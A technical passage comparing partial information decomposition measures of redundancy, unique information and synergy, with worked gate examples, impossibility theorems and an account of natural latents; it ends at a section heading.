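
Ince's measure, common change in surprisal, starts from the co-information of a single outcome:

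c = i(x₁;t) + i(x₂;t) − i(x₁,x₂;t)

Ince's measure counts c as redundancy only if c and the information from each source and from the pair all have the same sign. The idea is that two sources can overlap only where they change the observer's belief in the same direction. Ince calculates this on the highest-entropy distribution that preserves the joint distribution of the sources and the relationship between each source and the target. For the two-bit copy and the AND gate, this is the real distribution. Each outcome of the copy gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the redundancy is 0.

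The AND gate shows how the two measures differ:

| Inputs | Target | First input | Second input | Both inputs | Common change in surprisal | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0 | −0.170 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 | −0.170 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Average | | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.104 | 0.123 |

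*All values in bits. The three middle columns give the information about the target, and the last two give the redundancy.*

When the inputs differ, they change the observer's belief in opposite directions, so Ince's measure is zero. Shared exclusions gives a negative value. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the statement "the first input is 0 or the second is 1" leaves three possible outcomes. The target is 0 in two of them, so the probability that the target is 0 falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

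XOR is a harder test for shared exclusions. If both inputs are 0, the target is 0. The statement "the first input is 0 or the second is 0" leaves three outcomes, and the target is 0 in only one of them. The probability that the target is 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives −0.585 bits. The other input pairs give the same value, so the average redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each input alone carries 0 bits about the target, so its unique information must be +0.585 bits, and the synergy is 0.415 bits. The only decomposition without negative parts attributes the entire 1 bit to synergy, which many people would regard as the obvious answer.

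Supporters of shared exclusions do not treat the negative value as an error. They split the redundancy into two parts, neither of which is negative:

r = log₂ (1/p(x₁ or x₂)) − log₂ (1/p(x₁ or x₂ | t))

The first part is the information from ruling out outcomes in general (0.415 bits in the XOR), and the second is the misinformation from ruling out outcomes in which the target has its true value (1 bit). Liardi and colleagues conclude that negative atoms make sense as changes in belief, but not as amounts of information that someone could transmit or use. If the atoms are changes in belief, the XOR result means that the weaker "or" statement is misleading, even though neither input is misleading on average. It does not mean that either input alone helps predict the target.

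Ince's negative atoms have a different cause. When Kolchinsky made the target a copy of the first source, the second source's information about the target equalled the mutual information between the two sources. Ince's redundancy was usually larger than this, which made the second source's unique information negative. In Liardi and colleagues' comparison, Ince's measure satisfied the fewest properties (five) and BROJA satisfied the most (16).

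Finn and Lizier proposed another measure of this kind. They split each reading's information into an informative and a misinformative part, and take the smaller value of each part across the sources. This gives 0.561 bits of redundancy for the AND gate, which is more than either input carries, so each input has −0.25 bits of unique information. Milzman and Lyzinski (2021), in *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions*, tested whether this measure could detect interacting pairs of variables in simulated networks modelled on biological ones. Its atoms responded to any pair with high mutual information with the target, whether or not the two variables interacted. I_min produced few false detections in the same simulations but seemed to miss real interactions. This is evidence against using Finn and Lizier's atoms to detect interactions, but it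 may not apply to shared exclusions, which has a similar structure but a different formula.

### Dependency constraints and interventions

James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield start from a system with few dependencies and add them one at a time. They define a source's unique information as the smallest increase in information that results from adding the dependency between that source and the target. For two sources, this requires only two calculations of I(X₁;T|X₂). One uses the highest-entropy distribution that preserves both source–target relationships:

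q(x₁,x₂,t) = p(t) p(x₁|t) p(x₂|t)

In the first calculation, the sources are independent once the target is known. The second also preserves the relationship between the sources. The unique information is the smaller of the two results. For the AND gate, the results are 0.230 and 0.5 bits, so each input has 0.230 bits of unique information and the redundancy is 0.082 bits. This is much less than the 0.311 bits from BROJA, because q does not make the inputs identical.

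Lyu and colleagues define unique information using an intervention, following Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. They replace the first source with a new value drawn at random from p(x₁|t), so that it depends on the second source only through the target. The first source's unique information is the conditional mutual information between this new value and the target, given the second source. The resulting joint distribution is again q, so the AND gate has the same decomposition as before.

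This measure goes wrong when the sources are identical. Suppose a doctor has two printouts of the same result from test 1. The intervention replaces one printout with the result of a hypothetical second, independent test. Each printout then has 0.211 bits of unique information and the synergy is −0.211 bits, even though the doctor could throw either printout away without losing any information. Liardi and colleagues call this a major shortcoming. The dependency measure avoids this problem because its second calculation keeps the printouts identical and gives 0 bits. Neither measure provides a full decomposition for more than two sources.

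### Synergy without subtraction

Williams and Beer's equations give the synergy as what remains after subtracting the redundant and unique information from the total, so an unusual redundancy value can lead to an unusual synergy value. Gomes and Figueiredo show this by removing the outcome (1,1) from the two-bit copy and making the remaining three equally likely. Each source then carries 0.918 bits about the target, and the two together carry 1.585 bits. Kolchinsky's redundancy is 0, so the synergy is 1.585 − 2 × 0.918, or about −0.25 bits.

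Gomes and Figueiredo expected the removal to leave only unique information, divided equally between the sources. However, the removal makes the sources correlated, because a 1 in either now means a 0 in the other. Under BROJA, the 0.252 bits of mutual information between them are redundant, each source has 0.667 bits of unique information, and there is no synergy.

Kolchinsky's solution is to define synergy separately, using union information. This is the information that at least one source provides, and its definition mirrors the one for redundancy:

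I_∪ = min I(Q;T), over all variables Q that are above every source in the Blackwell order

The synergy is the total information minus the union information. Griffith and Koch had already proposed a measure of union information, the smallest value of I_Q(X₁,X₂;T) among the distributions Q that BROJA considers. Kolchinsky proved that his union information always equals theirs. BROJA can therefore be understood as measuring union information and deriving redundancy from it by subtraction. Kolchinsky argues that this is why BROJA's synergy extends to more than two sources but its redundancy does not.

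In the changed copy, the union information is the full 1.585 bits and the synergy is 0. The redundancy is also 0, but each source has 0.918 bits of unique information, so the parts add up to 1.837 bits, more than the two sources carry together. Kolchinsky accepts this because there is no formal reason for information to follow the set theory rule that the size of a union equals the sizes of the two sets minus the size of their intersection. He distinguishes a source's unique information from its "excluded information", which is the part of the union that the source lacks. In this example, excluded information is 0.667 bits for each source. Every quantity is non-negative and has a clear meaning.

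Gomes and Figueiredo define union information differently. They imagine two people who each know how one source relates to the target. The two can share this knowledge but never observe both sources together, so they assume that the sources are independent once the target is known. This is the distribution q again. The union information is

I_∪ = min { I(X₁,X₂;T), I_q(X₁,X₂;T) }

For the AND gate, q gives 0.541 bits and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.541 = 0.270 bits. The minimum is necessary because q can provide more information than the real sources do. If the sources are two printouts of test 1, q counts them as independent tests that provide 0.742 bits in total, but the printouts provide only 0.531 bits. Gomes and Figueiredo argue that synergy should be zero in such cases, since combining the real sources adds nothing beyond what q already provides.

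Their definition covers any number of sources, but one must first remove every source that is an exact function of the others. Otherwise, adding a duplicate of one AND input would raise the union information from 0.541 to 0.681 bits. A duplicate that very occasionally differs from the original is not an exact function of it, so the rule would leave it in and the union information would still jump. Neurons are rarely exact copies of each other, so this could matter in practice.

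Rosas and colleagues define synergy directly. They look for a variable that depends on the sources together but carries no information about any one of them, and measure how much information it carries about the target. The XOR of two independent bits is such a variable. It carries 0.311 bits about their AND, so the measure gives 0.311 bits of synergy. It also carries 1 bit about the two-bit copy, because it shows whether the two bits are equal, so the synergy there is 1 bit, although most of the newer measures give 0. Gomes and Figueiredo consider the condition too strict, since information could be synergistic and still reveal something about one of the sources. The method also doesn't identify redundant or unique information for two sources.

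Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, derive the parts from a sequence of states of knowledge about the target, not by subtraction. The sequence goes from no knowledge to what is common knowledge between the sources, then to what one gets by combining the conclusions from each source, and finally to what the sources reveal when read jointly. Redundancy is the gain from the first step and synergy is the gain from the last. The middle step contains the unique contributions, whose sizes depend on which source one reads first. In the AND gate, nothing is common knowledge, so the redundancy is 0. Whichever input one reads first contributes 0.311 bits, and the other contributes the remaining 0.5 bits. There is no synergy because the conclusions from each input reveal the inputs themselves, which determine the target. BROJA counts the same 0.5 bits as synergy because it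 allows each source only one value of unique information.

### Comparing the measures

The table gives the decompositions for both test systems. The sources in each system are interchangeable, so a single column gives the unique information for either source.

| Measure | Copy: redundant | Copy: unique | Copy: synergistic | AND: redundant | AND: unique | AND: synergistic | More than two sources? |
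|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min and MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Mages and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Synergy only |
| Kolchinsky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Griffith and Ho | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | Yes |
| Common change in surprisal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 | Yes |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | Yes |
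| Finn and Lizier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Dependency constraints | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | No |
| Intervention (Lyu and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | No |
| Gomes and Figueiredo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | Yes |
| Rosas and colleagues | – | – | 1 | – | – | 0.311 | Yes |

*All values in bits. Kolchinsky's synergy comes from union information.*

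The copy separates measures that compare only amounts of information from most of the others. Even the measures that give the copy no redundancy disagree about the AND gate, where their values range from 0.082 to 0.311 bits. Researchers should therefore name the measure they used whenever they say how redundant two neurons are. A difference of a few tenths of a bit between two studies may be due only to their different definitions.

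The right measure depends partly on how the sources relate to the target. Liardi and colleagues describe sources either as contributors that together produce the target, like the inputs of a logic gate, or as partial observations of a target that already exists, like medical tests. Some apparent faults of a measure arise only if one judges it by the wrong view. Both views apply to neural networks. Neurons that carry information about an image's label are like observations of it, while neurons that feed into a later neuron help to produce its activation.

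The number and type of variables also limit which measures can be used. Eight of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare work only for two sources. These include BROJA, the dependency and intervention measures, the measure by Harder and colleagues, and a version of MMI that gives zero redundancy when the sources are uncorrelated.

Researchers defined most of the measures for discrete variables, but several now have continuous versions. MMI needs only mutual informations, so it applies directly to continuous variables. Makkeh's group and others extended shared exclusions to continuous variables, and Pakman and colleagues did the same for BROJA. Milzman and Lyzinski extended I_min and Finn and Lizier's measure to continuous systems with two sources and a target. The dependency measure has a version for Gaussian variables. Kolchinsky defined his measure only for variables with finitely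 many values and left the Gaussian case to future work. So the main candidates for a full decomposition with many continuous sources, such as the raw activations of a layer, are MMI and shared exclusions.

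## Properties that no definition of redundancy can combine

Better measures cannot end these disagreements entirely, because some of the properties that researchers want contradict each other. Each proof is short and gives a small system in which the properties require two different values for the same quantity.

### The contested properties

The Williams–Beer axioms allow many different measures, so researchers have proposed further requirements. Most of the conflicts involve these five:

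- Non-negative atoms: no atom is ever below zero.
- Identity: if the target is the pair (X₁, X₂), the redundancy of X₁ and X₂ equals their mutual information.
- Independent identity: if X₁ and X₂ are independent, their redundancy about the pair (X₁, X₂) is zero. This is a weaker version of identity, which Ince proposed.
- Relabelling invariance: giving the values of a source or target new names, one for one, changes nothing.
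- Target chain rule: the redundancy about a target with two parts is the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

If R[T] is the redundancy of the sources about T, the target chain rule is

R[T₁,T₂] = R[T₁] + R[T₂|T₁]

R[T₂|T₁] is the redundancy calculated separately for each value of T₁ and then averaged. Three of the five requirements extend properties of mutual information to redundancy: non-negativity, invariance under relabelling and a chain rule. The other two, the identity properties, come instead from intuitions about the two-bit copy.

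### Three bits that do not fit into two

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved the best-known conflict in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), using a system now called the XOR-source-copy. Suppose that the left and right halves of an image are each dark or light, independently and with equal probability. Neuron 1 fires if the left half is dark, neuron 2 fires if the right half is dark, and neuron 3 fires if the halves differ. The neurons' outputs are the sources, which consist of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and their exclusive-or, X₃ = X₁ ⊕ X₂. The target is all three, T = (X₁, X₂, X₃).

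1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so T has only four possible values: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). They are equally likely, so the three neurons together carry 2 bits about T. Each neuron alone carries 1 bit.
2. Neurons 1 and 2 are independent. By independent identity, their redundancy about the pair (X₁, X₂) is 0.
3. Each value of this pair corresponds to exactly one value of T. For example, (0,1) corresponds to (0,1,1). T is therefore the same pair under new names, and by relabelling invariance the redundancy about T is also 0.
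4. The same argument applies to neurons 1 and 3 and to neurons 2 and 3, because every two of the neurons are independent and determine the third.
5. The redundancy of two neurons is the sum of all the atoms available from either one. If no atom is negative and the sum is 0, all of these atoms are 0. The information in the three neurons therefore does not overlap.
6. Three bits that do not overlap add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2. The other atoms would have to add up to −1 bit, so at least one atom is negative.

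The original proof shows that one atom is negative. Each neuron's bit can also be computed from the other two neurons, so the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} contain 1 bit each. All three lie below {12}{13}{23}, whose redundancy cannot exceed the total of 2 bits. Its atom is therefore at most 2 − 3 = −1 bit.

Rauh and colleagues assumed the full identity property, monotonicity and, without stating it, relabelling invariance. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, from December 2025, shows that independent identity is enough, that monotonicity is unnecessary, and that the conflict exists whenever there are three or more sources. There is no conflict with two sources, because BROJA has all three properties.

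The table shows how different redundancy measures divide the 2 bits.

| Atom | I_min and MMI | Shared exclusions | Kolchinsky's redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3} | 0 each | 0.415 each | 0 each |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} | 0 each | 0.170 each | 1 each |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | 0.245 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*All values in bits. The remaining atoms are zero. Kolchinsky does not use the lattice; the last column shows what happens if one puts this redundancy measure into it.*

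I_min, MMI and shared exclusions have no negative atoms here because they violate independent identity by counting independent neurons as partly redundant. Kolchinsky's measure satisfies independent identity, so it has the −1 bit atom from the proof.

Liardi and colleagues suggest that the system is difficult because its redundancy exists only among all three sources. Deleting any one neuron loses no information about the image, even though no two neurons share any information. A researcher who checked only pairs of neurons, using a measure with independent identity, would therefore find no redundancy and might wrongly conclude that the network needs every neuron.

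### One target in two orders

The target chain rule leads to a conflict even when there are only two sources. Suppose we keep only neurons 1 and 2 as sources, and the target records whether the left half is dark (X₁) and whether the halves differ (Z = X₁ ⊕ X₂).

Neuron 2 carries no information about the left half, and redundancy cannot exceed what either source carries, so the redundancy about the left half is 0. Once the left half is known, the state of neuron 1 is also known, so neuron 1 provides nothing more and the redundancy about Z is also 0. The total is 0 bits.

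We can instead start with whether the halves differ. Neither neuron alone provides any information about this, so the redundancy is again 0. Once we know whether they differ, each neuron's state determines the other's, and either one determines whether the left half is dark. By the equality condition in the monotonicity axiom, adding a source does not change the redundancy if we can compute an existing source from it. The redundancy is therefore the 1 bit that neuron 1 carries about the left half, and the total is 1 bit.

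The order of a target's parts should not matter, but the chain rule gives 0 bits in one order and 1 bit in the other. Therefore, no measure can satisfy both the chain rule and the Williams–Beer axioms. Liardi and colleagues and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* reached this result independently. Finn and Lizier had earlier used the same system to prove a conflict that also involved the identity property, and they took this as evidence of problems with identity. The newer proofs do not use identity, so dropping that property does not resolve the conflict.

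Allowing negative atoms is not enough either. The proof uses only two consequences of the axioms: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. Any measure that satisfies the chain rule in both orders must violate one of these. Shared exclusions violates the first:

| | Part considered first | Other part, given the first | Total |
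|---|---|---|---|
| Williams–Beer axioms, left half first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Williams–Beer axioms, difference first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions, left half first | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Shared exclusions, difference first | −0.585 | 1 | 0.415 |

*Redundancy in bits.*

The two orders agree under shared exclusions, but only because that measure assigns redundancy to neurons that carry no information. Finn and Lizier's measure also satisfies the chain rule, but it counts 1 bit as redundant when the target is a copy of one source and independent of the other.

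Liardi and colleagues explain that learning part of the target can change how the sources relate to each other. For example, two independent binary neurons become exact opposites once we learn that their values differ. Mutual information between one source and the target avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the other sources.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how redundant two neurons are about a target with many features, such as an object's shape, colour and position. With most measures, the sum of the redundancy about shape, the redundancy about colour given shape, and the redundancy about position given both depends on the order of the features and need not equal the redundancy about all three together. The researcher has to calculate that redundancy directly.

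Adding detail to a target can even reduce redundancy. For the AND gate, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output, but Rauh and colleagues point out that this falls to 0 if the target also records the inputs, and the shared information becomes unique information. Any measure with independent identity gives 0 for the more detailed target, because the inputs determine the output and the target is therefore equivalent to the pair of inputs. If such a measure could also never be negative, and never fall as a target gained detail, it would have to give 0 for the AND output too, and independent sources could never be redundant.

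### When one source is already known

*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, October 2026) proves another conflict. It concerns how redundant two neurons are for someone who already knows the state of a third, a natural question in network analysis.

In Gutknecht's example, the target T and a switch C are independent fair bits. Source 1 is the logical OR of C and T, source 2 is their AND, and source 3 is C. If C = 0, source 1 equals T and source 2 is 0. If C = 1, source 1 is 1 and source 2 equals T.

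One way to answer the question is to fix the switch, calculate the redundancy of sources 1 and 2 for each setting, and average the results. If no atom can be negative, the average is 0 bits, because in each setting one source is constant and so carries no information.

Another way, based on the lattice, is to take the redundancy between "source 1 with the switch" and "source 2 with the switch" and subtract what the switch provides alone, which is 0 bits. Without the switch, sources 1 and 2 carry 0.311 bits each and 0.5 bits together, so their co-information is about 0.123 bits. If no atom is negative, their redundancy is at least this large, and adding the switch to both sources cannot reduce it. The result is therefore at least 0.123 bits, and I_min gives 0.5 bits.

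Gutknecht proves that requiring the two methods to agree, a condition called the source chain rule, is incompatible with non-negative atoms for three or more sources. The shared-exclusions measure and Finn and Lizier's measure both satisfy the rule. They assign 0.21 and 0.42 bits, respectively, to the redundancy between sources 1 and 2 alone, but both assign 0 bits when each source is combined with the switch.

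Researchers who use non-negative atoms should therefore say which method they use to define redundancy "given" a third neuron. Fixing the switch tests whether the two neurons are informative on the same inputs. The lattice method tests whether someone who knows the switch can get the information by also observing either neuron, even if the neurons are informative on different inputs.

### Measures and properties compared

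The review by Liardi and colleagues gives a proof or counterexample for nearly every combination of measure and property. The table below lists their results for measures described earlier.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Non-negative atoms, two sources | Non-negative atoms, more sources | Identity | Independent identity | Target chain rule | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, MMI, Mages and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
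| BROJA, dependency constraints | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intervention (Lyu and colleagues) | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kolchinsky, Griffith and Ho | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Common change in surprisal | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared exclusions, Finn and Lizier | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*A dash means that the measure does not cover more than two sources. Continuity means that a small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in redundancy.*

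All 19 measures in the review satisfy relabelling invariance, but none satisfies strong symmetry, which requires redundancy to stay the same when a source and the target are swapped.

Liardi and colleagues also entered the known theorems into Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They used it to find the largest sets of properties with no known conflict. If one keeps the Williams–Beer axioms, the target chain rule always has to go. For two sources this is the only loss, which leaves 19 of the 20 properties. For more sources there are three options:

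- give up non-negative atoms as well, which leaves 18 properties;
- give up strong symmetry and relabelling invariance, which leaves 17;
- give up strong symmetry and both identity properties, which leaves 16.

A definition that gives up monotonicity instead can satisfy the chain rule, but it can't have non-negative atoms or satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, which leaves 17 properties.

These numbers are upper limits because Z3 can only use the theorems it is given, so a set that passes may still contain an undiscovered conflict. No existing measure has all the properties in any of these sets, and Liardi and colleagues take this as a sign that more conflicts exist. Counting properties is also a poor way to rank measures, because some properties follow from others and they are not equally important.

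### What researchers propose to give up

The pointwise measures allow negative atoms, on the view that negative values represent misinformation. Griffith and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only the information one can compute with certainty from every source. It also gives negative synergy in the switch example, but Gutknecht knows of no interpretation for that value.

I_min, MMI and shared exclusions violate independent identity. Bertschinger and colleagues' example of two agents supports dropping that property, but it does not support the full bit of redundancy that I_min and MMI assign to the two-bit copy.

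Chicharro would give up relabelling invariance instead. According to Liardi and colleagues, he argues that redundancy can depend on what the target consists of, so a pair of copied bits need not be equivalent to a single variable with four values. This blocks step 3 of the XOR-source-copy proof. The objection is that information is a reduction in uncertainty, and uncertainty depends on the probabilities of the possibilities, not their names. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* compares this to a weather forecast, which should not become less certain when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

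The same work constructs a decomposition that applies I_min to one part of the target at a time. This guarantees non-negative atoms, identity and the chain rule for the order in which the parts are listed, but the atoms depend on that order. For neurons 1 and 2 in the image example, the decomposition gives each neuron 1 bit of unique information if the left half comes first. If the difference comes first, it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. These are the two rival answers for the two-bit copy, and few datasets have a column order that could justify choosing one over the other.

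A more radical solution is to give up the lattice or its equations, as Kolchinsky does. In the XOR-source-copy, his measures give each neuron 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy and 2 bits of union information. The unique parts add up to 3 bits, more than the total of 2. Critics reply that the result is no longer a decomposition, and that if the parts do not add up, at least one cannot mean what its name suggests. Kolchinsky's numbers make sense if "unique" means only that not all the other neurons share the information. Each bit is also available from the other two neurons together, so adding the three bits counts some of the information twice.

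Gottwald and Braun avoid the conflict by letting unique contributions depend on the reading order. In any order, the first two neurons contribute 1 bit each and the last contributes nothing, so the total is 2 bits. Ay and colleagues keep both identity and non-negative atoms by using a different lattice, which merges several of the redundant atoms and so gives a less detailed result.

### Choosing a measure for a network

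Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the question and the data, and suggest first deciding what information independent sources should share. For example, in a system that changes over time, the sources might be the past states of two components and the target their joint future state. If the components do not interact, one would expect each to provide only unique information, which favours a measure with independent identity.

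Atoms must be non-negative if they represent usable amounts of information, but they can be negative if they describe changes in belief. The chain rule is worth keeping if the main question is how information about a complex target divides among its features. Keeping it limits the choice of measure to shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's measure.

Continuity matters when one estimates probabilities from limited or noisy data, because a discontinuous measure can turn a small sampling error into a large change in redundancy. Additivity requires the redundancy of two unrelated systems taken together to equal the sum of their separate redundancies, which is useful for combining results from different scales. BROJA and Kolchinsky's measure are additive, but MMI and shared exclusions are not. Some measures for discrete variables also require every combination of values to have a probability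 above zero, which rules out systems where one neuron is an exact function of others.

For two neurons with a few activation levels and a class label as the target, BROJA is a reasonable choice because its atoms are non-negative and it satisfies identity and continuity. With three or more neurons, every choice has a more serious drawback. I_min and MMI can give a full bit of redundancy for independent neurons, and shared exclusions can give redundancy for neurons that carry no information about the target. These errors have different causes, so a finding that holds under both MMI and shared exclusions is more convincing than one that holds under only one of them.

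## Natural latents: abstraction defined through redundancy

A PID starts from a chosen target and measures the information that several sources share about it. But someone who wants to discover the concepts inside a network does not yet know the target. The theory of natural latents starts from the observed variables and looks for another variable that captures the information they share. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has argued since about 2020 that concepts such as "temperature" and "tree" are information that many parts of the world carry redundantly.

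Wentworth does not expect PID to help with this. He told Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed his work in 2023, that PID deals with small systems, where he doubts any definition of redundancy has the properties he wants. The conditions he later developed with David Lorell concern only whether a single variable can contain everything the observed variables share and nothing else. They do not divide information into atoms, as PID does.

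### Information that survives at a distance

Most details of an object make no noticeable difference far away. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise soon drowns out a hair's effect. Different animals and machines therefore have reason to keep track of the same few facts. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world.

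An early result, the telephone theorem, makes the idea more precise. As in the children's game, a message passes along a chain of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each depending on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information I(X₀;Xₜ) can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each variable carries almost the same information about X₀ as the next one.

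Suppose the message has two random bits, and each person in the chain copies the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The first person's copy carries 1.531 bits of information about the message, the second person's carries 1.320 and the tenth person's carries 1.008. Almost all the information that reaches the tenth person is the first bit. Information that travels far along the chain is redundant because everyone earlier in the chain also has it.

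A gear's rotation is another example. One can estimate how fast the gear turns from the average speed of the atoms in any small patch and the patch's distance from the axis, but one can't recover the speed of a particular atom from a patch on the other side of the gear. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the name "redundant information hypothesis" for the general claim that every natural abstraction is a function of redundantly represented information.

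The hypothesis does not include the converse, that every function of redundant information is a concept. The gear's temperature and speed are both redundant, so some power of one multiplied by some power of the other is also a function of redundant information, but nobody uses such a product as a concept. The hypothesis also has little content unless most information is not redundant. Wentworth attributes this lack of redundancy to noise, chaos and the weak interactions between distant things.

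### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth tried several definitions of redundant information, including whatever survives when one repeatedly redraws parts of a system at random. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses two conditions instead. Let X₁ and X₂ be observed variables (observables), and let Λ be a latent, an unobserved variable that a model includes to explain them.

- Mediation: the observables are independent for anyone who knows the latent, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
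- Redundancy: each observable determines the latent by itself, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Mediation ensures it contains all the information the observables share, and redundancy ensures it contains nothing else. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Both chunks have the same temperature, so one can measure it in either, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal practically nothing more about those in the other.

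Real cases are almost always approximate, so the theory allows small errors. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the observables given Λ, I(X₁;X₂|Λ). The redundancy error for each observable is the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ).

The mixed system from earlier has the sources X₁ = (W, A) and X₂ = (W, B), where W, A and B are independent fair bits. The table compares four possible latents.

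| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error for X₁ | Redundancy error for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = (W, A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both observables, (W, A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*All values in bits. The redundancy errors are conditional entropies.*

The constant contains too little and the last two latents contain too much. Only W is natural.

These conditions do not involve a target, so a natural latent can differ from what a PID counts as redundant. In the system where each source holds a different half of the target, the sources also share an irrelevant bit C, which is their natural latent even though they have no redundancy about the target. Conversely, the inputs of an AND gate are independent, so their natural latent is a constant, but most PID measures find some redundancy between them about the output. Natural latents can therefore reflect source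 redundancy but not mechanistic redundancy.

### Weak and strong redundancy

With more than two observables, mediation requires all of them to be independent for someone who knows the latent. Redundancy then has two versions. Strong redundancy requires every single observable to determine the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that the latent is still recoverable after the loss of any one observable:

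H(Λ|X₁, …, Xₙ without Xᵢ) = 0 for every i

With two observables the versions are the same, because losing one leaves only the other.

If we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, any single flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from strongly redundant. But any 999 flips give almost the same estimate as all 1,000, so the bias is approximately weakly redundant.

In the XOR-source-copy, the choice between weak and strong redundancy determines whether the three neurons have a natural latent. Neurons 1 and 2 are independent bits, and neuron 3 is their exclusive-or. Let the latent be the full list of outputs. Any two neurons determine the third, so this latent is weakly redundant. It also mediates, because it leaves no uncertainty about any neuron, so it is a natural latent of 2 bits. Under strong redundancy, no natural latent exists. Neurons 1 and 2 are independent, so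 a latent that can be computed from each of them separately must be constant, and conditioning on a constant does not make the three neurons independent. Weak redundancy can therefore include information that is available only from several observables together.

Weak redundancy also leads to worse guarantees, because the known error bounds grow with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many observables into a few large groups, such as the first and second halves of a long series of die rolls. Each half is enough to estimate the die's bias, so strong redundancy becomes realistic. The same approach works for general properties of dogs. A particular dog may have three legs, but two random groups of 1,000 dogs will give nearly the same statistics.

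### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation and another latent Λ′ over the same observables satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ is the only channel between X₁ and X₂, so any information present in both must also be in Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of the dependencies between variables, but there is also a short proof that uses only standard properties of entropy.

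1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

   H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

2. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁).

3. Now take the other term. Adding X₂ to Λ′ cannot reduce the information they provide about X₁, so the chain rule gives

   I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂)

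4. The last term here is at most the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing X₂, which is H(Λ′|X₂).

Together, these steps give

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly. If they are small, Λ leaves little uncertainty about Λ′. Each error involves only one of the two latents, so the bound holds however the latents are related.

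The bound is exact for the constant in the table. Its mediation error is 1 bit and W has no redundancy error, so the theorem allows up to 1 bit of uncertainty about W for someone who knows only the constant. The actual uncertainty is also 1 bit.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Every mediator determines it because it is a redundant latent, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant latent, since as a mediator it determines all the others. In the gas, a complete description of the molecules between the two chunks is a mediator, and it determines the temperature. The temperature in turn determines whether the gas is above 50 °C, which is a redundant latent.

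It follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. They contain the same information, even if they represent it differently.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties could lead different minds to the same concepts. A system with limited capacity benefits from the smallest summary that still lets it predict one part of the world from another. If some of a system's inputs may be missing or faulty, it also benefits from information that it can get from any one of them. This is a plausible argument about what training or evolution favours, but the theorem does not cover learning.

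### Translating between two agents

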